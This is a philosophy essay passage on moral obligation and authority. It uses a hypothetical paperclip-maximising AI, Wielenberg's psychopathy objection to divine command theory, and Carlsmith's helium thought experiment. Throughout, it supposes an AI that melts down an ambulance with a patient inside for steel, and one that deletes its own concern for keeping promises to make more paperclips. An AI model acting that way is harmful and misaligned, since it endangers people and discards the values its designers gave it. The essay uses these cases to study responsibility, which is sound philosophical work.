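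Unlike the maximiser, another machine might have worship as a second final goal and value an hour of it as much as 400 paperclips. When its factory can make 1,000 paperclips an hour, this machine keeps working, just as the maximiser does. When steel runs short and the factory can make only 300, it stops and worships. The duty can move this machine, though it neglects the duty when production is high. The maximiser keeps working as long as an hour's work yields even one paperclip.

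Anselm might not think this machine has the freedom he wanted for the angels, since its choices follow from an exchange rate somebody else set. William Wood does model the devil's fall with economists' theory of consumer preferences, and argues that the devil's choice could be rational from the devil's own point of view. But if God gave the devil those preferences, it is hard to see why the devil should answer for them.

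Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Anselm* explains that Anselm thought God and the good angels have free will although they cannot sin. So the one-willed angel's inability to do otherwise isn't enough to place it outside justice. Anselm defined freedom of choice as the power to keep one's will upright for the sake of uprightness itself. The one-willed angel lacks that power, and so does the maximiser, which can return the wire but never because returning it is right.

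This seems a good reason to deny that the maximiser could be a just agent. It is a weaker reason to deny that the maximiser has duties, because most duties don't require us to act from a particular motive. For example, a man who repays a loan only because he fears the bailiffs has still fulfilled his duty to repay it.

Anselm probably would have denied that the angel owed justice. He thought that lacking justice is a fault only in a will that ought to have it, and that a will ought to have it only once God has given it. On this view, the devil still owes justice, even though he cannot recover it by himself, because he received it and threw it away. Similarly, a machine that once cared about keeping promises, but deleted that concern so that it could make more paperclips, would surely still have its duties. If so, being unable to care does not always cancel a duty, and anyone who thinks it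 does for the maximiser has to explain why its history makes the difference.

### Whether not caring is a kind of inability

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If a child is drowning in Lisbon, a woman in Oslo has no duty to pull him out. For the same reason, the maximiser may have no duty to worship.

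However, the maximiser can kneel. It has the time and a body that can do it, and it would kneel at once for 5,000 paperclips. On one common account of ability, a person is able to do anything she would do if she chose to. The maximiser would kneel or return the wire if it chose to, so on this account it is able to do both.

This account has a well-known weakness. A woman terrified of spiders might pick one up if she chose to, yet be unable to make that choice. We may want to say that she can't pick up the spider, and that the maximiser can't return the wire. But her terror gets in her way even when she has excellent reasons to overcome it, whereas nothing gets in the maximiser's way, and it would return the wire if doing so gained it more paperclips. We would not take her phobia very seriously if a similar incentive could remove it.

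If not caring were a kind of inability, people would also lose their duties as they became more selfish. A miser who could barely bring himself to pay his workers would have a duty to pay them, while a miser who loved money even more would have none. One could reply that even the worst miser might once have become a better man, which isn't true of the maximiser. That may affect how harshly we should judge the miser, but it is hard to see why his workers' right to their wages should depend on it.

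So the maximiser is able to return the wire in the sense that a duty to return it requires. Worship is more difficult, because it requires reverence as well as kneeling, and the maximiser cannot revere God simply by choosing to. Few people can either, but some duties require us to acquire an ability we lack. A man who has promised to interpret at a meeting in Budapest next year ought to learn Hungarian, even if he can't speak it today. In the same way, a maximiser that can rewrite itself could first give itself the capacity for reverence and then worship.

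A maximiser that can't rewrite itself has no such route. If "ought" implies "can", it has no duty to worship, and the second stipulation of the worship case is false of it. A theist might answer that debts can outlast the ability to pay them, since a tenant still owes her rent after a burglar has taken all her money. But the tenant agreed to pay and may be able to next month, while the maximiser agreed to nothing and will never be able to revere anyone. The worship case is safer if we suppose that the maximiser can rewrite itself, or if we replace worship with a duty that requires only outward conduct.

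### Psychopaths and divine commands

The claim that someone can have a duty only if they can respond to it applies most clearly to divine command theory, which holds that God's commands make actions obligatory. Wielenberg (2020), in *Divine command theory and psychopathy*, argues that this theory cannot explain how psychopaths, who have little or no capacity for compassion or guilt, have obligations. One psychopath, who had knocked a petrol station attendant unconscious, explained that he hadn't wanted to go home for his wallet to pay for a case of beer. He did not seem to notice that his action called for a moral justification.

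Divine command theorists usually agree that God has to communicate a command before it can bind anyone. They don't think that people have to know that it comes from him. If a walker finds a sign that forbids trespassing, she should keep out even if she has no idea who owns the land, because she can see that the sign has authority. Wielenberg infers that people must at least be capable of recognising a command's authority. He imagines a city that runs short of money and puts up stop signs in your neighbourhood made of coloured paper and crayon. You understand what they tell you to do, but you have no reason to think they are official. Wielenberg thinks that such signs do not oblige you to stop, even if the city has told all your neighbours that they are genuine. His argument then runs:

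1. Some psychopaths are incapable of grasping that moral demands have authority and force.
2. A divine command obliges only those who are capable of recognising it as authoritative and as having imperative force.
3. So, if divine command theory is true, these psychopaths have no moral obligations, and nothing they do is wrong.
4. But every psychopath has some moral obligations.
5. So divine command theory is false.

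Johnson (2023), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Some People to Rape and Murder?*, rejects the first step, arguing that Wielenberg moves too quickly from psychopaths' lack of moral emotions to the claim that they cannot have moral knowledge. Johnson draws on David Baggett, who points out that someone can know he has strong reasons to go on a diet without feeling any inclination to start. Baggett also observes that psychopathy comes in degrees, and that studies of moral judgement have included almost nobody with the most extreme scores. Wielenberg needs only a few psychopaths who are completely blind to moral authority, but they would be among the people researchers know least about.

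Johnson adds that if a psychopath's conscience fails to inform him, God can do it in other ways, such as through his parents or by telling him directly. This reply is less convincing, because some researchers think psychopaths understand moral standards only as rules that other people happen to follow. Someone like that could hear from his parents every day that stealing is wrong and learn only that they have a rule against it.

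Pruett (2023), in *Divine Command Theory, Robust Normative Realism, and the Argument from Psychopathy*, rejects the fourth step. He holds that people have an obligation only if they would be responsible for violating it, and he doubts that extreme psychopaths are responsible for anything. On his view, what these psychopaths do is bad, and everyone else has a duty to stop them, but the psychopaths do nothing wrong. He thinks it would be as pointless for God to command them as to shout at a deaf person.

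Pruett also turns the argument against Wielenberg, a moral realist who doesn't believe in God and who thinks obligations are decisive reasons. If "ought" implies "can", Pruett argues, decisive reasons cannot oblige people who cannot respond to them. Wielenberg's own theory would then exempt the same psychopaths. Wielenberg could answer, as Russ Shafer-Landau does, that moral reasons apply even to people who are completely blind to them. But a divine command theorist could give a similar answer. Pruett quotes C. Stephen Evans, who holds that people have an obligation as long as they know an act is obligatory, and that those who cannot respond have only an excuse.

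Flannagan (2021), in *The Psychopath Objection to Divine Command Theory*, thinks that Wielenberg uses "obligation" in two senses. An objective obligation depends on the actual facts, and a subjective one depends on what the agent believes. In 2015, police in Auckland shot David Cerven, a robber who had told them he was armed and seemed to be pointing a gun, but had no gun. Flannagan says that the police violated an objective obligation but not a subjective one. He argues that blame depends on the subjective kind, and that the crayon signs show only that a driver who ignores them is not to blame. He seems right about the signs. If they are official, a driver who ignores them may have broken the law without deserving a fine. Wielenberg (2023), in *The Psychopath Challenge to Divine Command Theory*, maintains that the objection is still a serious problem for the versions of the theory that Evans,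 Robert Adams and William Lane Craig defend.

### A driver who knows the signs are official

Unlike Wielenberg's psychopaths, the maximiser knows that the duty to worship binds it. It is like a driver who has heard from the city that the crayon signs are official, knows that he ought to stop, and drives on because he is in a hurry. If someone asked the maximiser to justify melting down the ambulance, it would understand what kind of answer they wanted and know that it had none.

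Whether the maximiser satisfies Wielenberg's second step depends on what it means to recognise that a demand has "imperative force". Johnson thinks it means knowing that one should comply, in which case the maximiser recognises this force as well as anyone. If it means feeling some pull to comply, the maximiser doesn't recognise it. Johnson's reading fits the purpose of the requirement better. Adams, from whom Wielenberg takes the phrase, was objecting to the idea that God might hold people guilty for failing to guess what he wanted. It is unfair to punish people for breaking rules they had no way of knowing, but the maximiser doesn't have to guess what is demanded of it.

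The implications of Pruett's view are less clear. He thinks that a moral agent needs access to moral truths and control over its actions. The maximiser has both, and probably more of each than any human. But he also suggests that people have obligations only if they can respond to moral reasons, and the maximiser responds to these only by forming beliefs. Pruett's psychopaths can neither see moral reasons properly nor act on them, so he does not need to decide which failure removes their obligations.

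His comparison with shouting at the deaf suggests that the first failure matters more, because a deaf person doesn't hear what we shout. We often address rules to people who hear them but will never obey. A law against burglary applies to incorrigible burglars, and one of its purposes is to settle what the police may do about them. Craig likewise suggests that God issues general commands partly so that he can hold those who do evil responsible. A command that will never change the maximiser's behaviour could still serve this purpose, if it is the kind of agent that anyone could properly hold responsible.

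### Doing wrong and deserving blame

A person can do wrong without deserving blame. The forgetful borrower did wrong to keep the wire, but few people would be angry with him. Craig similarly says that if psychopaths really don't know right from wrong, their acts are still wrong, but they are not culpable. Johnson objects that this misses Wielenberg's point, because a divine command theorist first has to explain how such people could have violated any command. The maximiser does not raise that difficulty because it knows the command, so we can ask separately whether it is to blame.

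Philosophers disagree about whether to blame psychopaths. Matthew Talbert, whose view Pruett describes, thinks that treating someone with contempt or ill will is enough to make a person morally responsible. A psychopath who ignores his victim's protests treats them as if they counted for nothing, and the victim can reasonably resent that, whatever made the psychopath that way. Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not responsible, because they can't properly tell moral rules from conventional ones. Most small children know that coming to school in pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Someone who sees no difference between these two kinds of rule may not understand what he does to the people he hurts.

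Levy's argument does not excuse the maximiser, because it can explain the difference between pyjamas and hitting. Talbert's argument applies more easily, but not perfectly. The maximiser gives the patient in the ambulance no weight in its decision, which looks like contempt. But people who feel contempt for someone usually think that his claims don't matter, whereas the maximiser agrees that the patient has a claim on it and that it ought to respect this. It does not have a low opinion of him, so whether it shows contempt depends on whether contempt requires such an opinion or whether treating his life as worth less than a handful of paperclips is enough.

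Gary Watson distinguishes two ways of holding people responsible. Sometimes we judge that a bad act shows what the person who did it is like. We can judge the maximiser in this way, since it melted down the ambulance deliberately, in pursuit of its only final goal. At other times we hold people to account, by demanding that they explain themselves, apologise and make amends. In making these demands, we assume that people could come to see them as justified and comply for that reason. The maximiser can see that they are justified but could never comply for that reason. It would apologise if it expected an apology to lead to more paperclips, and it would melt down another ambulance if it expected that to lead to even more.

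I therefore think that the maximiser would do wrong, provided that some duties bind agents whatever they want. Unlike a landslide that buried the ambulance, it would know that the patient had a right to live, and it could have chosen to stop. Holding it to account would be pointless because it cannot care, but it would still have done wrong. If its designers deliberately gave it this goal, we would do better to direct our demands at them, because they could have cared about the patient.

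## Would a moral truth that moved nobody have any authority?

If some duties bind agents regardless of what they want, the maximiser does wrong when it melts down the ambulance. We find this easy to accept partly because we care about the patient. But there might be a duty we care about as little as the maximiser cares about the patient.

Carlsmith (2020), in *Alienation and meta-ethics*, imagines a moral truth that moves no human. In his example, everyone has an overriding duty to make as much helium as possible. Philosophers eventually prove this, and the rest of us understand the proof and find no mistake in it, but nobody feels any inclination to make helium. Visiting aliens who do care about helium are appalled that we spend our time on games and on one another instead, and we carry on as before even though we know they are right.

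Carlsmith is asking what we should do once we have taken everything into account, so we can't dismiss the duty to make helium the way Anna can dismiss the green-hat rule. That duty is disturbing only if it has normative authority over us.

Some people might make helium simply because it was right. Carlsmith imagines them looking for things to like about it, or raising their children to like it. They would have the general desire to be moral that Svavarsdóttir thinks good people have. The maximiser has no such desire, so to make the cases match, we have to suppose that people lack it too. Then none of them would make helium, even if it were easy and they had nothing else to do.

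Carlsmith wonders whether the case makes sense, because it is hard to see what could prove that helium is the highest good without also showing us something good about it. He compares three views. According to externalist realism, what we should do doesn't depend on what we value, and we might understand it perfectly without caring. On this view, we could have a duty to make helium. Internalist realism agrees that what we should do is independent of our values, but holds that anyone who fully understood it would come to care. With enough patience, the aliens could then win us over, and we could win over the maximiser. Internalist anti-realism is a form of subjectivism. On this view, we should make helium only if we would want to after ideal reflection, and the maximiser should make paperclips.

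Internalist realism appeals to Carlsmith most, but he admits that he can't explain how learning a fact could reshape someone's desires regardless of what they were before. He concludes that the most important question for his own life is whether externalist realism is true. On the other two views, the wisest version of himself would always wholeheartedly support what he should do. If externalist realism is true, he might understand everything and still not care about his duty at all. That is a reason to hope that externalist realism is false, but it is not evidence that it is.

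### The same question in both directions

The helium case tests views about the maximiser. Anyone who says that the maximiser has a reason to spare the ambulance, although it could never care, must say whether we would have a reason to make helium. If we would, then everything we love might be a distraction from what matters. If we wouldn't, they have to explain why morality's authority over us depends on our concern, when its authority over the maximiser doesn't depend on the maximiser's concern.

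| Reply | Would a duty to make helium have authority over us? | Does our morality have authority over the maximiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Alien duties are possible but unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Morality could not be about helium | There could be no such duty | Yes |
| Authority comes from what an agent cares about | No | No |
| "Should" refers to our own standard | Helium would not be what we should make | It should spare the ambulance, but may have no reason to |

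A realist who accepts that alien duties are possible is at least consistent. People have had to accept many truths they didn't like, and a moral truth might be another. This realist has a harder time explaining why alien duties are unlikely.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose values assume that an envelope in a platinum chest deep inside Mount Everest contains a ranking of all the worlds the robot could bring about. The robot tries to do whatever the envelope ranks highest. It has never seen the envelope, so it relies on its hunches. Then it learns that whatever produced those hunches had no connection with the envelope. As far as it now knows, the ranking could put anything first, including helium.

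If evolution gave us our moral intuitions because they helped our ancestors survive, a realist may be in the same position as the robot. Enoch answers that survival is at least somewhat good, so beliefs that evolved because they promoted survival will tend to be roughly right. But someone who thinks only helium matters will deny that survival is good in itself. Enoch assumes that morality isn't alien in order to show that we can know what it requires.

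Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends moral realism, denies in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) that morality could be about helium. He holds that the basic moral truths could not have been different, and that we already know pain is bad and helium is not the ultimate good. *Ethics and Theism* (2025) defends a similar view by comparing morality with arithmetic. The claim that it is wrong to torture a child to death just for fun is not true by definition, but it seems to be true in every possible world, as 2 + 2 = 4 is.

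Chappell grants that a fool might want only to maximise helium, even after ideal reflection. He thinks the fool would be mistaken because people matter and helium doesn't, and that this explains the mistake better than the fact that the rest of us would never care so much about helium. He also thinks the moral truth could surprise us a little. For example, he takes seriously the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He is nearly certain that he would not accept this view even after ideal reflection, but he thinks it might still be true. If what we would accept on ideal reflection determined what was right, we could not be mistaken in this way.

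This reply passes the test without privileging us. The same truths bind us and the maximiser, and we are lucky enough to care about some of what they concern. A helium-lover could answer that helium, not people, is what really matters. That doesn't refute Chappell, since anyone can take a true claim and replace its subject with something else. But people who disagree about the shape of the Earth can test their views by sailing round it, whereas Chappell and the helium-lover can each appeal only to what seems right to them on reflection.

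Calling an alien morality impossible also doesn't explain why the true one has authority. If truth were enough to give a morality authority, it is hard to see why its content should matter, and a true duty to make helium would have had just as much authority. If morality has authority because people matter, telling the maximiser this would not give it any new information.

### What we would do anyway

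Subjectivists take the helium case as evidence for their view. Most of us feel the proof would give us no reason to change our lives, and subjectivists say this is because we don't care about helium. They must then say that the maximiser has no reason to spare the patient, and accept the same verdict about the consistent Caligula.

Our feeling about helium may instead arise because we know that helium doesn't matter and so can't take the case seriously. Similarly, if someone asked us to suppose that seven is even, we would still doubt that two people could share seven coins equally. A realist can therefore explain the feeling as well as a subjectivist can.

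Carlsmith returns to the robot to offer a different kind of support for subjectivism. The robot now learns that there is probably no envelope. Suppose the envelope, if it exists, gives action A ten points and action B four, and that otherwise both get zero. If the robot gives the envelope a probability of 0.5, A's expected score is 5 and B's is 2. At a probability of 0.001, the scores are 0.01 and 0.004. A still scores higher, so the robot carries on as if the envelope existed. Carlsmith imagines it asking for money to look for platinum chests in hidden dimensions.

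Carlsmith has met philosophers who reason like this about morality. They suspect that nothing matters unless there are moral facts beyond the natural world, and they doubt that such facts exist, but they ignore the possibility that nothing matters when they decide what to do. Carlsmith doubts that he is like the robot. He imagines that he and a friend have learned for certain that there are no such facts, and then find a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. They cut their hands getting it free. He doesn't think that what they had learned would have made them hesitate.

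In *A Menagerie of Duties?*, Matthew Bedke argues that moral judgements are not beliefs about non-natural properties. If they were, people would tend to give up their moral judgements on accepting evidence that there were no such properties, and Bedke thinks people don't.

Carlsmith admits that his example is far from conclusive. It suggests that our concern for a deer doesn't depend on a theory about moral facts, but the same could be said of the maximiser's concern for paperclips, since it would go on making them if it learned that there were no moral facts. The example is therefore evidence about our motives, but it does not show that what we care about is the source of authority.

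Subjectivism can also imply duties that seem alien to us. In another essay, Carlsmith worries that if the right answer in ethics is whatever we would conclude after enough thought, we could end up concluding "maximize bricks!", and that would then be the right answer. Suppose Anna learns that, after a thousand years of flawless reflection, she would care only about bricks. She might find this as alien as the proof about helium. She can ignore the bricks if her present concerns have authority, but then subjectivists can't say that reflection always corrects her. If her later concerns have authority instead, she has a reason to make bricks that she can't care about now. Carlsmith's best guess is that ethics is a very general way of deciding what to do, which leaves the choice to Anna but doesn't tell her whether to trust her present concerns or her later ones.

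Yudkowsky's account of moral words avoids alien duties more directly. It implies that the aliens have proved only that making helium is "h-right", so we can agree with them and go back to our games. We can also truly say that the maximiser should spare the ambulance. But, as with the pebble-sorters, the account doesn't explain why our standard would have more authority than the aliens' over an agent that cares about neither.

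### Whether goodness has to earn its authority

Many realists are non-naturalists, who think that moral facts are something beyond the facts that science studies. The term "non-natural" is hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, G. E. Moore, from whom the view descends, later admitted that his early attempts to explain the term were untenable.

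Shamik Dasgupta argues in "Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority" (2017) that we would need an explanation of why non-natural properties have authority over us. Suppose some outcomes have an extra property that no scientist could detect. Calling it "goodness" does not explain why anyone should promote it, just as calling a man "Judge" does not entitle him to send people to prison. If the aliens proved that helium had this property, we might reasonably ask why that should matter to us. Chappell's *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* quotes Korsgaard, who had earlier asked why we should restrain our private interests for the sake of a property we can say so little about.

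Chappell replies that this gets the view backwards. Non-naturalists start with goodness, which everyone already takes to matter, and conclude that it can't be reduced to anything else, rather than discovering a strange property and then calling it goodness. They think we should help a patient because he is in pain, which is what makes his condition bad, and not for the sake of a non-natural property. Similarly, a student gets a first because her essays are clear and original, and getting a first doesn't make them any better.

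This is a good reply to the charge that non-naturalists care about the wrong thing. It is less helpful against the maximiser, which agrees that the patient's pain is bad and asks what that has to do with making paperclips. Chappell can say that calling something bad already means saying that it counts against bringing it about. The maximiser may agree and still not see how the pain gives it a reason.

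Perhaps Dasgupta asks for more than any theory could provide. Subjectivists say that our concerns have authority, but the stamp collector who wishes he could stop collecting may ask why he should do what he cares about. If subjectivists answer that he cares even more about stopping, he can ask why that matters. Every explanation of authority has to stop somewhere. Non-naturalists stop at goodness. This seems a better place to stop than an undetectable property of helium, but that is because we already understand what is good about helping someone in pain.

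### Bedke's dilemma

Bedke's dilemma concerns what a non-naturalist should do on learning the non-natural facts. In a simple version, an infallible oracle announces that the pain of dogs has no non-natural properties. A non-naturalist thinks badness is a non-natural property, so it seems to follow that a dog's pain isn't bad. Bedke (2022), in *Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm*, argues that it would be immoral to let our moral views depend on such facts and irrational not to. In an earlier paper, he compares changing one's mind in response to them with deciding that someone's pain doesn't matter because of the colour of their skin, or because the winds on Mars have changed direction.

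Chappell replies in *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019) that a non-naturalist can give up non-naturalism instead. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident in that theory and 99 per cent confident that a dog's pain is bad, and treats the two questions as independent. The oracle rules out only the possibility that both are true:

- Non-naturalism is true and the pain isn't bad: 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007
- Non-naturalism is false and the pain is bad: 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297
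- Non-naturalism is false and the pain isn't bad: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003

These add up to 0.307. Her confidence that the pain is bad should now be 0.297 ÷ 0.307, or about 97 per cent, so it has hardly changed, while her confidence in non-naturalism falls to about 2 per cent. Similarly, someone who heard from the oracle that only helium had a non-natural property could reasonably conclude that the property wasn't goodness.

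Enoch gives a similar reply using the idea of junk knowledge. Someone who thinks that thoughts depend on the brain also accepts that if she has no brain, she has no thoughts. But if a scan showed that her skull was empty, she would give up her theory rather than conclude that she wasn't thinking. Likewise, a non-naturalist can believe that if there are no non-natural properties, nothing is bad, without being ready to conclude that nothing is bad if she learned that there were no such properties. Camil Golub has questioned Bedke's assumptions about how anyone could learn the non-natural facts.

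Bedke answers that a non-naturalist will be less confident about some moral questions than about her theory. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident in non-naturalism but only 60 per cent confident that a fish's pain is bad. If the oracle says that a fish's pain has no non-natural property, then by the same calculation her confidence that it is bad falls to about 7 per cent. She has almost stopped caring about fish, although she has learned nothing about how they feel.

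Chappell thinks such a change can be reasonable, and that everybody faces cases like it. Suppose the oracle rolls a hundred-sided die. She will use the letter F to mean "bad" unless it lands on 100, in which case F will mean something else. She then says that everything you thought was bad is F, with one exception. Whatever your theory of morality, you have to decide whether to change your mind about the exception.

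The die example shows that it can be reasonable to learn about morality indirectly. But there the oracle is probably telling you that something isn't bad. In the fish example, she mentions only a missing property, and the moral conclusion comes from the non-naturalist's theory. Bedke's objection therefore still has some force where people are unsure about morality and very sure about metaphysics. The best protection against it is to be less sure about metaphysics, which seems wise in any case.

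### A God who loved helium

In the worship case, the maximiser knows that its God is righteous. We could try to reverse the case by imagining a creator who is perfectly devoted to helium and commands us to revere him for it. We might obey him out of fear, but few of us would call him righteous. For the cases to match, we would have to know that he is righteous, and it is hard to understand what that could mean.

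Robert Adams proposes that an action is wrong if it is contrary to the revealed commands of a loving God. *Ethics and Theism* replies that the commands of a loving person would serve equally well, because the proposal's moral content comes from the word "loving". We understand God's love by thinking of ours and supposing that his is greater. If his love were nothing like ours, telling us to be good as he is good would give us no guidance.

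A righteous God couldn't turn out to want only helium, because righteousness involves things like love and justice, which we already value. We could say the same of a righteous human being. But this reasoning doesn't explain why God has authority over the maximiser, which finds love and justice as alien as we find a passion for helium.

Divine command theory also faces something like Bedke's dilemma. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, soldiers throw babies into the air and catch them on their bayonets. If that is wrong only because God forbids it, someone who became convinced there was no God would have to conclude it wasn't wrong. *Ethics and Theism* points out that nobody needs to settle whether God exists before condemning the soldiers.

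Theists often object that God's goodness is part of what he is. In a comment on *Ambiguously Normative Testimony*, a reader called Aron argues this against Chappell, who had said that God has a nature independent of morality, so we can always ask whether that nature explains morality. Aron suggests defining God as the being on whom all other beings and their properties depend, so that moral properties would depend on him too. But this definition doesn't tell us what God requires, so it doesn't rule out that he requires helium. Adding that he is righteous does rule it out, but only by relying on our existing understanding of righteousness.

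A believer can still expect God to surprise us, as Chappell expects the moral truth to. Carlsmith imagines waking up in hell, caged by demons who tell you that you have done great wrongs, that God wills your confinement, perhaps for ever, and that you must not try to escape. You can't see that this is just. If fully understanding our duty always leads us to endorse it, you can at least be confident that full understanding would lead you to agree with the right answer, whether that was to submit or to resist. On externalist realism, submitting might be right even if you could never see why, however wise you became.

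One Christian who accepts externalist realism told Carlsmith it would be a comfort to know that the punishment should happen. That may be true for someone who already trusts God. But a prisoner who could never see the justice of her punishment, however much she understood, would have only God's word that he was righteous, and a creator who loved helium could make the same claim.
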